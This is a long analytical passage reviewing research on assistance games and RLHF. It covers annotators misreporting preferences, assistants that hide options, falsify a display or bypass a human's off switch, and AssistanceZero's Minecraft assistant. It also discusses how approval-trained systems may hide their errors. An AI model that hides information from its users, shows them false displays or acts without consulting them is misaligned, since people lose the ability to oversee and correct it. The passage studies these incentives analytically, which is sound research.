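RLHF has the several-humans problem on a large scale, because companies fit one reward model to the judgements of many annotators. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when annotators differ in ways that the model's inputs don't capture. They proved that the standard method ranks answers by a voting score called Borda count, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer to a random alternative.

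This score does not measure how much people care. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. RLHF then teaches the chatbot to leave out this information, even though it only mildly annoys the majority and is very important to the other applicants.

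Borda count also rewards lying. Suppose A, B and C are chatbot answers, worth as much to Ann and Bob as the arms were, and each ranking gives 2 points to the first answer and 1 to the second. Honest rankings give each answer 2 points, and a random choice among them is worth 1/3 to Ann. If she ranks B first, it gets 3 points and wins, which is worth 0.4 to her. The collegial remedy can't help here, because an annotator usually gains nothing from the comparison itself. She therefore loses nothing by ranking falsely, and β is zero.

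Later work therefore changed the counting rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) imagine three annotators whose honest ratings of an answer are 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5. If the first annotator reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 she wants. The median is 6 either way, so under a median rule she gains nothing by lying.

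Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what a system must give up for such protection. In one of their examples, the system chooses between an action with features (½, ½) and one with features (¾, 0). One annotator values only the first feature, and another values only the second. Honest feedback leads to the first action, which gives the first annotator ½. If she pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other annotator likes it, their reports on that feature cancel out, the system picks the second action, and she gets ¾.

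They then used Gibbard's theorem to prove that any fully strategyproof method, one that never rewards misreporting, can do k times worse than the best policy when there are k annotators. With ten annotators, the group might get only a tenth of the possible benefit. Their own method estimates each annotator's feature weights separately and takes the median of each weight, allowing for error in the estimates. If the available policies offer enough freedom to vary each feature independently, the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more data, and if the number of annotators also grows, the result approaches the best policy.

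These arguments show that annotators could gain from lying, but not that they do. Siththaranjan and colleagues used real judgements in their experiment but studied a different kind of hidden disagreement. Annotators were told to favour helpful answers in half of the comparisons and harmless answers in the other half. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies, a reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. A version that estimated a range of scores for each answer, and judged it by the low end, did so 13.4% of the time. The disagreement came from the instructions, and nobody was trying to sway the result.

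### Imported theory and a new prediction

Little of the RLHF work draws on the 2020 papers. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention them in one clause, as earlier work on mechanism design, and take the point about misreporting from Michael Dummett's 1998 work on voting. Conitzer and colleagues base their discussion of strategic feedback on Gibbard and other social choice theorists. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite both of these later papers but neither of the 2020 ones. The two lines of research overlap more in authors than in results, since Hadfield-Menell and Russell each worked on assistance games and on one of the later papers.

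Even the Borda result is older than RLHF; Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace its central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking tournament players. They also survey a result that bears on the problem with arm B and that, like the Borda result, came from social choice theory rather than assistance games. If each annotator makes only one comparison, nobody can distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preferences.

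The 2020 papers borrowed much from earlier work. The impossibility result is Gibbard's, and the measure of how far a mechanism falls short of the best total payoff comes from research on voting. Economists had already studied lies that involve some loss to the liar, and Fickinger and colleagues describe their model as a softer version of one in which the system catches any lie too far from the truth.

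They added the observation that a robot's teachers may lose by misleading it even if nobody fines them, because a demonstration is also an action with consequences. This leads to the falsifiable prediction that people who share a robot should mislead it less as their own demonstrations matter more to them and the robot's later actions matter less, and should stop misleading it beyond a point the theory specifies. Removing the single-human limitation did not require this prediction, so it counts as new. However, an economist who knew the work on costly lies might have expected the general pattern, so assistance games deserve less credit for it.

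The extension to several humans stays within the programme's core only if the group takes the place of the single human. It otherwise fits well, because it keeps the hidden rewards and depends more on the humans being players than most of the work on imperfect humans did.

On that generous reading, the shift is theoretically progressive, mainly because of the prediction about costly demonstrations, and the bandit results are modest mathematical progress. The 2020 papers tested strategic behaviour only in simulation, so on their evidence the shift is not empirically progressive. An empirical test would need little more than groups of volunteers, three arms with different payoffs for each person, and an adjustable number of demonstration pulls.

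## When human and assistant see only part of the world

In the 2016 game, both players see the whole state of the world, and θ is the only private information. Real assistants and their users rarely both see everything. An assistant that searches the web reads pages its user never opens, and the user knows things about her own work that the assistant can't see. Shah and colleagues allowed for partial observation in their 2020 definition but did not study its consequences.

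Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, showed that an assistant that shares the human's payoff can have a reason to keep her from seeing something, even if she is perfectly rational. This is surprising because she would only use the information to pursue their common goal.

### What the new game adds

A partially observable assistance game adds a set of possible observations for each player and a probability for each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions. Neither player sees the state directly. Each player acts on their own observations and actions so far, and the human is still the only one who knows θ.

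The 2016 reduction to a single-agent problem relied on the assistant having no private information. When the assistant may have some, finding the best pair of policies becomes as hard as solving a general decentralised POMDP. If the human and assistant could tell each other everything they saw, the problem would again reduce to an ordinary POMDP.

The assistant's actions can also change what the human observes. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with her observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but given her a strictly more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if anyone could produce the second by blurring the first, without knowing the state. For example, a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree is more informative than one that shows whole degrees, because rounding a reading removes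 a digit that can't be recovered from the rounded value.

"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" uses the word "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can allow for whatever it hides, so she ends up less certain but not systematically wrong. This argument holds only to the extent that she knows the policy.

### An assistant with nothing to tell

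If the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, the two always have an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant takes no interfering action. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, which lets programs run on graphics processors, on a remote machine that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The human then either runs an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or does nothing, which is worth 0.

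Without a log, the experiment is worth (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant switches the log on first, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its own failures. Earlier research on RLHF found that training on human approval can give a system an incentive to hide the same kind of error message.

### Hiding a version that won't work

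The answer changes when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. Suppose CUDA comes in two versions. The human sees a list of the versions available to install, but only the assistant knows which of them are compatible with her other software. It can't talk to her, but it can remove versions from the list. She then picks one and gets a payoff of 1 if it is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

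Each version is either available or not, and either compatible or not, which gives 16 combinations. In nine of them no version is both, and the example rules those out. The other seven are equally likely:

| Versions available | Cases | Right choices from the full list | Right choices if the assistant removes incompatible versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only version 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only version 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
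| Both | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 7 |

With the full list she gets 6/7 on average, because she has to guess when both versions are available. With the shortened list she always gets 1. Removing a version counts as interference, since the assistant could have left the list alone without changing anything else. So every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference. The human can take the shortened list at face value. Emmons and colleagues use ten versions in their example, but two are enough.

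This only seems to contradict the standard theorem of decision theory that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off, because she can always ignore it. The theorem concerns one person facing a signal whose meaning is fixed. Here the assistant decides what to remove based on what it knows, so a gap in the list carries information. Someone who saw that version 2 was missing, without knowing why, would know less than someone with the full list, but someone who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns which ones will work. She can no longer tell whether a missing version was unavailable or incompatible, but that makes no difference to her choice.

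Emmons and colleagues therefore give a further definition of interference that compares whole policies instead of single actions. An assistant's policy interferes if another policy would have had the same effects on the world and left the human better informed, given that she knows which policy the assistant follows. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference. The proof extends the old theorem's reasoning to two players. It starts from a pair in which the assistant interferes, replaces the assistant's policy with the more informative one, and has the human blur the extra information herself, so that she acts just as before.

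The assistant also doesn't need interfering actions if it can exchange unlimited messages with the human without effort or delay, because it can tell her which versions work. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

### A person who decides by immediate outcomes

Sometimes the assistant is the one who needs information. A human is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a great deal whether a machine uses graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly whether a CPU comes from Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference. Today both machines use CPUs and differ only in the CPU's maker, and getting the one she prefers is worth 1. Later the assistant must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, and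 the right choice will be worth 10.

Suppose she is equally likely to favour either type. If the assistant shows her the true descriptions, she picks her favourite maker and gets 1. Her choice reveals nothing about GPUs, so the assistant has to guess later and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. The assistant can instead alter the display so that one machine appears to have GPUs. Her choice then reveals which type she favours. She gets her preferred maker only half the time, worth 0.5 on average, but the later choice is worth the full 10, for a total of 10.5.

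An optimal human could reach 10.5 without any interference by agreeing with the assistant beforehand that choosing the first machine means "I prefer GPUs". Real users are unlikely to give up the machine they want to follow such a code. Emmons and colleagues prove that in this game no optimal pair of strategies combines an honest display with a human who takes the best immediate outcome. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the human has the information that needs to be shared. If messages can go both ways, the human states her preference, the display stays honest, and the total rises to 11. Emmons and colleagues point out that having the assistant ask for her preference becomes a burden when it has many decisions to make.

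This is much closer to deception than shortening a list is, because the display is false. A human who knows the policy would know that some of the GPU machines she sees are fake, but an ordinary user would believe they were real.

### A person who makes mistakes

Interference can help even when neither player has private information, if the human follows the exponential choice rule from Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example. Under this rule, called Boltzmann rationality, she picks the best option more reliably when β is higher or the options differ more in value. In one example, she wants to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her either the full manual, which states which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary, which states only which is better.

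With β = 1 and the manual, her average payoff is

½ · 7 · e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ · 1 · e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86.

With the summary, she values the better flag at 4 and gets

4 · e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93.

The manual hurts because half the time she learns from it that little is at stake, and she then picks the wrong flag 27% of the time. With the summary, her error rate is always below 2%. For any β there is a game in which the assistant has to interfere in this way, under both definitions. But when β is close enough to zero, meaning the person's choices are very noisy, the fuller signal does at least as well.

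The result depends entirely on people being careless when they know the difference is small. Emmons and colleagues explain it by saying that a manual is complicated and easy to misread, but the calculation doesn't include a manual's length or difficulty. This is the least convincing of the reasons for interfering, and it gains only 0.07.

### How much to hide

To see how these pressures trade off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopper choosing among five products. Each product has two scores between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The shopper sees the first score for every product, while the assistant sees the second score for some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the shopper picks among the rest by the Boltzmann rule. They proved that the assistant should hide the products with the lowest second scores, counting any score it hasn't seen as 0.5.

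They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. The extreme cases can also be calculated exactly from the rules. If the assistant has seen two scores, the average value of the chosen product is:

| Products hidden | Shopper picks at random | Shopper always picks the best score she can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

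With a random shopper, the assistant should hide all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her. With a careful shopper, it should hide just one, and the benefit is tiny. The simulations show the same pattern between these extremes. They also show that hiding products only does harm when the assistant has no private scores, and that the assistant should hide more products as it sees more scores. The shopper in these results is a formula, so they are not evidence about people.

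### The off switch again

The 2016 off-switch theorem also assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and keeps the rest, including that the human is rational, that she and the assistant share a payoff, and that asking her does not reduce it.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can run the code, ask her first, or drop the plan, which is worth 0. Running the code is worth:

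| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and consults her only about new code, the average rises to 7/4, because the pair gain the 3 from running old code on version 1.0, which she would have refused. No other pair of policies does as well, so the pair do best when the assistant bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same payoff.

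Garber and colleagues also worked out when the original theorem survives. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, always asking is optimal, even if both are ignorant of much else. If the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to ask. It would be reasonable to expect a steady progression between these two cases, with the assistant asking more as the human learns more. They found a counterexample, again with files to delete:

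| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees only on 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she would also agree on 1.1, so asking every time would earn 7/6. But running code A without asking earns 4/3, so the assistant asks a better-informed human less often. In another example, about fixing bugs, the assistant also asks less often when it can see less itself.

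Part of the explanation is that asking is itself a signal. If the assistant asks only about code B, she knows when asked that the code is B and can refuse exactly where going ahead would lose 5. But Garber and colleagues get the same reversals with a human who infers nothing from being asked. More information also lets the pair act in new combinations of cases, and sometimes the best combination requires asking less.

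More communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the assistant ask less often. In one example, the assistant sees one of three situations, two of them rare. If it can't send messages, it always asks, and the average payoff is 7.5. If it has two messages, it can use them to tell the human which rare situation it sees, and act without asking in the common one. This raises the average to 9.75. The rare situations can be made as rare as one likes, so an assistant with two messages may hardly ever ask. With a third message, it can describe everything it sees, so it goes back to always asking and the average rises to 10.25. The published payoffs contain a flaw, because an assistant with two messages can also reach 9.75 by always asking. Reducing the small penalties for acting in the common situation by a quarter breaks the tie, so the conclusion stands.

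A designer therefore can't assume that adding a status message to an assistant will make it consult people more. That is guaranteed only when the assistant can convey everything it has observed, which is least realistic for systems that observe far more than their users do.

### What "no deception" can still mean

In 2025, *AssistanceZero* claimed that assistance games "remove incentives for deception", because the assistant's payoff depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. Later passages claim only that the games would reduce the incentive or could remove it. Stuart Russell co-wrote this paper and both papers on partial observation. In the formal game that *AssistanceZero* defines, both players see the whole state, which rules out the cases in which the assistant has private observations.

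The claim holds in one sense. An assistant that shares the human's payoff gains nothing from her approval itself, so it has no reason to make bad work look good. The CUDA log illustrates this. The claim fails if it means that the assistant will show people everything or never show them anything false. That would require either a human who chooses optimally and an assistant with no private observations, or free communication in both directions and a human who makes no mistakes.

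The distinction also matters to outside observers. An assistant might shorten a list to spare its user a bad installation or to conceal its own error. Emmons and colleagues accept that real assistants may interfere for both good and bad reasons, and suggest telling users when it happens and letting them override it. Since assistance games don't rule out interference, hidden information is not necessarily a warning sign, and an auditor would also need to know why the assistant hid it.

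### A surprising result that weakens the safety case

The 2016 paper did not announce this extension, but it is an obvious next step from a definition that gave both players a full view of the world. The extension led to results that nothing in the earlier work suggested. An assistant with the right payoff can hide options from a rational person, and informing her better can make it consult her less. Both papers also handled the exceptions as Lakatos thought mathematicians should, by identifying the assumption that the earlier results depended on and working out what happens without it.

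Some of the credit belongs to economists, who had already studied the value of information in games with common interests. Garber and colleagues take from them the theorem that better information never lowers the best payoff. The results depend on the programme's core to different degrees. The examples with the CUDA list and the manual have only one possible θ, so they would apply to any team whose members see different things. The file-deletion game needs something that only the human knows, but this could be the operating system just as well as a preference. Only the cluster example depends on hidden preferences, and there the trouble arises because the human could teach the assistant but doesn't.

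Even so, this is the strongest mathematical progress among the extensions so far. It is theoretically progressive because its predictions differ from those of a rival. A system trained on approval is predicted to hide its failures, whereas an assistant trained on the shared payoff is predicted to reveal them and hide bad options instead. Neither paper tested this with people, so on their evidence the shift is not empirically progressive. Emmons and colleagues list human experiments as future work, and Garber and colleagues ask whether situations like their examples are common in practice.

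To test the theory convincingly, researchers would train an assistant on the shared payoff without building in any filtering, give it knowledge that its users lack, and let real people choose. The theory predicts that the assistant will hide more options as it knows more, that people will choose better from the shortened list than from the full one, and that hiding options will become unnecessary once the assistant can send messages that people find easy to use. The second prediction could easily fail, since users who don't know why an option is missing may go looking for it.

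Confirmation would improve the programme's record by Lakatos's standard but weaken its best-known safety argument. The argument is that an assistant will let people stop it, which is now guaranteed only when they know what it knows or it can tell them everything. People have the most reason to want an off switch for systems that see much more than they do, but those systems are the least likely to meet either condition.

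## Solving large assistance games

Most of the games described so far have a handful of possible goals and end after a few moves. A real person could have any of an enormous number of goals, and helping her could take thousands of moves. According to *AssistanceZero*, researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings because solving them looked impossible, and all earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

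### A shorter list of options

In the 2016 reduction, the coordinator chooses from an exponentially long list of rules for the human. Malik and colleagues found that a planner can skip this choice. The human knows both the state of the world and θ, so once the planner has fixed how the assistant will respond to each of her actions, it can work out her best action for each θ directly. Planning runs backwards from the end of the game, so the later responses are already available at every step, and the planner compares only the assistant's own actions. With three actions for each player and ten values of θ, the number of options per step falls from 177,147 to 3.

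They proved that the shortcut never discards the optimal policy. It also works when the human makes mistakes, provided that her chance of choosing an action depends on the action's value given how the assistant will respond. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

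With the speed-up, they could see how optimal partners behave in less trivial games. Suppose a sandwich takes one meat and two bread, while soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The assistant starts with meat, which both recipes need. A human who wants soup adds tomatoes. One who wants a sandwich does nothing, because adding bread would be consistent with either dish. As in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, the assistant can infer what she wants from her waiting. Partners who follow this solution always make the right dish, whereas pairs in which the human cooks as if she were alone fail up to half the time.

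Malik and colleagues then tried the game on 12 volunteers. Each volunteer cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected to be taught and one that assumed its partner was ignoring it. The volunteers knew which robot was which. They played once with each robot on each of four recipe sets, which contained two, three, four and five dishes. Across all four sets, the robot that expected to be taught did better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five dishes, and 10 of the 12 volunteers preferred it overall. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots.

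The appendix calls this strong evidence, while the main text calls the study "very preliminary". The main text is more accurate, since each robot played only 12 games with five dishes. But the pilot matters because Milli and Dragan later found no benefit in expecting real people to teach. Their assistants only watched recorded routes, whereas these robots cooked alongside the people teaching them. Teaching may help more when the teacher can see how the learner responds, but the pilot is too small to establish that.

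### Training with a stand-in for the human

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* trains two neural networks together instead of computing a plan. The networks move around a grid and collect objects. One, the principal, sees which of two kinds of object is valuable, and the other, the assistant, has to infer this from the principal's movements. Both gain a point for each valuable object and lose a point for each worthless one. After training, a person takes the principal's place.

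Nobody programmed the two networks with a way of communicating. When each of the principal's moves carried a penalty of 0.4, the assistant learned to do nearly all the collecting, and it could identify the valuable objects even from the principal staying still. The pair earned 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for a principal working alone and 4.0 when the assistant could see the target.

In another version, neither network could see beyond the neighbouring cells, and the assistant saw the target in only half of the games, so the principal could not know whether the assistant needed help. An assistant that had not seen the target learned to step into the principal's view, and the principal answered by moving one step closer if the object was worth collecting. The 2016 paper said assistants could be expected to make an effort to learn, and this one did so without being told to, although the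 researchers had designed the game so that asking would be useful.

Ten people then played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without one. They averaged 4.2 points with it and 3.8 alone, a significant improvement. The assistant went after the wrong kind of object in 12% of games. In the rest, people did as well with it as the network it trained with had. The researchers attributed the errors to habits that each pair had developed during training. In one experiment, each pair always set off in the same direction, but the direction differed between pairs. This is a mild version of Hadfield-Menell's mismatched codebooks, and it arises because the assistant trained with only one partner.

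### A house that only one player can see

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and seven colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a much larger game, a simplified version of Minecraft, where players build with cubes. The human sees a blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only the blocks already in place and the human's actions. The players cannot talk, so the assistant can't ask about the house.

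The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 locations. Each holds one of ten types of block, including air. At every step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. That makes more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment.

The blueprint is θ. Both players receive a reward equal to the fall in edit distance, the smallest number of placements and breaks that would turn the current blocks into the house. A correct placement or break therefore earns 1, and an incorrect one loses 1.

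The blueprints come from houses that volunteers built when asked to make any house they liked, and the researchers set some of these aside for testing. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, but the game is still manageable because people's houses are fairly regular, so the assistant can infer a good deal about the rest of a house from a few blocks of wall. The assistant can also help before it knows much, for example by digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it, though it needs much more specific information to help with decorations.

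### Why the standard method stops building

If the human's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a single-agent problem, the assistance POMDP of Shah and colleagues. The researchers first tried to solve it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO plays many games and gradually raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. It easily learns to build a house from a blueprint, but without one it learns to do almost nothing.

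There are nine types of block besides air, so an untrained assistant that places blocks at random is right at most one time in nine. Each placement then earns on average at most 1/9 − 8/9, or about −0.78, while doing nothing earns 0. PPO therefore learns to stop placing blocks long before it learns which blocks would be right.

The reward is also a noisy signal, because it includes the reward from the human's actions, which the assistant barely controls, and because a sensible guess about the house will sometimes lose a point. PPO has to learn from this one signal both what the human is building and how to help. The researchers tried more than 20 variants, and the best built 7.2% of the house.

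Even that variant needed an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block and a reward based only on its own actions. The researchers warn that using this reward "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous", because the assistant could gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. In effect, they had improved PPO by giving up the shared payoff, which is part of the programme's core.

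### Four outputs and a search

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the house from deciding what to build. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind algorithm that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero chooses moves by tree search, simulating many possible continuations and favouring moves that turn out well. This requires information about what each move will lead to and what the result is worth. An assistant lacks this information because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the blueprint.

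AssistanceZero fills these gaps with a neural network that reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

- a policy, which suggests promising actions for the assistant;
- a value, which estimates how much reward is still to come;
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house;
- a human action prediction, which gives the probability of each thing the human might do next.

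In each simulation, the search picks an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, and works out the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses. If a certain block belongs at a certain location with probability p, placing it there is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so placing it immediately pays off when p is above one half. The search continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before, where the value output estimates the rest. After many simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often.

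The goal prediction makes the enormous number of possible houses manageable. An exact belief would need a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints, but this one needs only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all brick, the network can give a 50% chance of stone at every location, but these probabilities don't capture the fact that the whole wall will match. The network makes up for this by predicting the house again as the game goes on, so a single stone block can change its prediction for the entire wall.

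Training is also much easier because the program running the simulated games has the blueprint and can correct the network's prediction for every location at every step, whereas PPO gets a single noisy number. The program also corrects the network's prediction of the human's next action. The policy output learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value output learns from the rewards that followed.

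The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 games with unfamiliar houses and a simulated human that imitates real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The human acts here by placing and breaking blocks. AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training and used only the policy output, so its lead doesn't come from extra computation during the game. But the assistant contributed nothing without a memory of earlier moves. It evidently has to learn what the house looks like from what happens during the game, as the theory implies.

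### Learning to imitate five people

An assistant that works well with a simulated human may be useless to a real one. To improve the simulations, the researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. The person built alone in nine sessions and had help in the other nine from an experienced Minecraft player who did not see the blueprint.

The comparison covered eight human models of three kinds. Two learned by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. Three learned to copy the recorded actions. The last three used piKL, which combines copying with tree search, so that they acted like people but also looked ahead for reward. The table gives the better-predicting version of each copying method. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to the actions people took when building alone.

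| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Copying | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Copying and search | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

If these errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, the combined model typically gave the person's actual next action a probability of about 14%, while the PPO model gave it about 1 in 200,000. The PPO figure is so low partly because the reward-only models build far too efficiently, finishing almost the whole house while real people are less than halfway through. The blocks can also be laid in many equally good orders, and training only for reward doesn't favor the order that people use.

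The PPO model's failure matters beyond Minecraft because the researchers designed it to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Fisac and colleagues used this rule for the human in their teaching game, and Emmons and colleagues used it for their careless shopper. The rule is part of the programme's protective belt, and here it fitted real people very badly. The assistants that trained with the two reward-only models also performed worst when paired with other simulated humans.

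A model that only copies the recordings, by contrast, builds too slowly, because small errors take it into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. The combined model came closest to people's pace while still predicting their actions well, and the final assistant trained with it.

This simulated human is barely a player in the 2016 paper's sense. It plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it never deliberately acts to teach. Any teaching has to come from habits it copied from the recordings. *AssistanceZero* cites the 2016 paper to justify a human who considers only the state and θ, but in the optimal policies described there, her action may also depend on what the assistant currently believes.

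### Tests against imitation and with real players

The researchers compared the final assistant with two others that they trained by imitation. One resembles an autocomplete tool. It learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict the human's next action without seeing the blueprint, and it acts when its confidence is high. They produced the other by training this network further on recordings of the expert helper. This is similar to supervised fine-tuning, which companies use to prepare language models for RLHF.

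The combined human model needed 245 actions on its own. The fine-tuned assistant built 2.9% of the house and reduced the human's actions to 241, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26.0% and reduced them to 179.

Sixteen people took part in the human study. Each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four, in random order, were alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

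This is a result about the world, and it could easily have been negative. The assistant had trained with a simulation based on five people, then helped 16 others build houses it had never seen. Milli and Dragan had shown how easily a benefit in simulation can disappear with real people.

The comparison with imitation is much less informative. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero trained for about 8 million simulated steps with the correct blueprint as feedback. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but this could not give it more examples of good help.

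The researchers did not train an assistant with full RLHF. They explain that RLHF usually treats the system as a single agent and asks people to compare single responses, and that nobody can easily judge whether an assistant should have moved left or up. This explanation is fair, but without that comparison the study doesn't show that assistance games beat their main rival.

A simpler and more revealing comparison would have been with an assistant that uses the same goal prediction and places any block with a predicted probability above one half. If that assistant did nearly as well, most of the credit would belong to predicting houses, and little to planning in a game.

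The setting was also favourable in other ways. There was only one environment, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. Repeating this elsewhere would require a large set of goals that resemble what users will want. Without one, the assistant may override people too often, as happened in Milli and colleagues' simulations. The participants also had a blueprint, so they knew θ exactly, whereas someone designing her own house would change her mind during construction.

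### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee on how far its policy is from the best one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, released in July 2026, provides such a guarantee for a simpler, repeated game. In each round, the human acts on her current preference and the assistant then responds. Her preferences may change between rounds, but the players' actions do not affect them.

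The difficulty is again the number of policies. With ten preferences and three actions for each player, there are 3¹⁰ × 3³, or about 1.6 million, pairs of policies. As in Malik and colleagues' method, the human's best policy is easy to find once the assistant's policy is fixed. The assistant's policy sets one response to each of her actions, so she chooses the action and response that together best suit her current preference.

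A new response adds less value to a long menu than to a short one, a property called submodularity. Fast approximate methods exist for problems with this property. The method used here first lets each place on the menu hold fractions of several responses, which makes the problem easy to solve. It then picks one response at random for each place, with probability proportional to its fraction.

The random step loses some value. Suppose she has ten actions and each place on the menu contains one tenth of a response that would satisfy her. The fractions add up to one, so the easy version counts her as fully satisfied. After the random picks, the chance that at least one place holds the right response is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. As the number of places grows, this chance falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

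Together, the two players are guaranteed to earn at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4) over T rounds. With sixteen times as many rounds, the shortfall is only about eight times as large, so the shortfall per round about halves.

If the players agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, T, so quadrupling the rounds is enough to halve the shortfall per round. The human uses the code to communicate a new policy to the assistant through a series of actions. Hadfield-Menell's maze worked in much the same way and also required both players to have the same codebook.

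The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a 63% share in every game of this kind while also limiting the shortfall. The proof assumes, as nearly all computer scientists believe, that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in the large class called NP. The limit applies even though the players want the same thing and each round ends after two moves. The result concerns the worst case, so many everyday games may be much easier.

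The human's part is demanding. She has to run the menu calculation herself and change her policy only rarely, while the assistant can use any of a broad family of standard learning methods. The guarantee also doesn't cover a game like the Minecraft one, where a single preference lasts for hundreds of moves. The researchers list that case as future work.

### Was learning from corrections a discovery?

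Making large games solvable removes a known difficulty, so it is a repair. The faster methods count as progress only if they also revealed something else. The most promising candidate is a behaviour that *AssistanceZero* calls "emergent". In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. The human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then removed the others.

Some invented numbers show where this comes from. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.8 to a wall four blocks high and 0.2 to one three blocks high. Each block in the fourth row is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so it places five of them. The human breaks one. Suppose she would do this with probability 0.3 if the wall should be three blocks high, but only 0.01, by a slip, if it should be four. The probability that the wall should be three blocks high rises to

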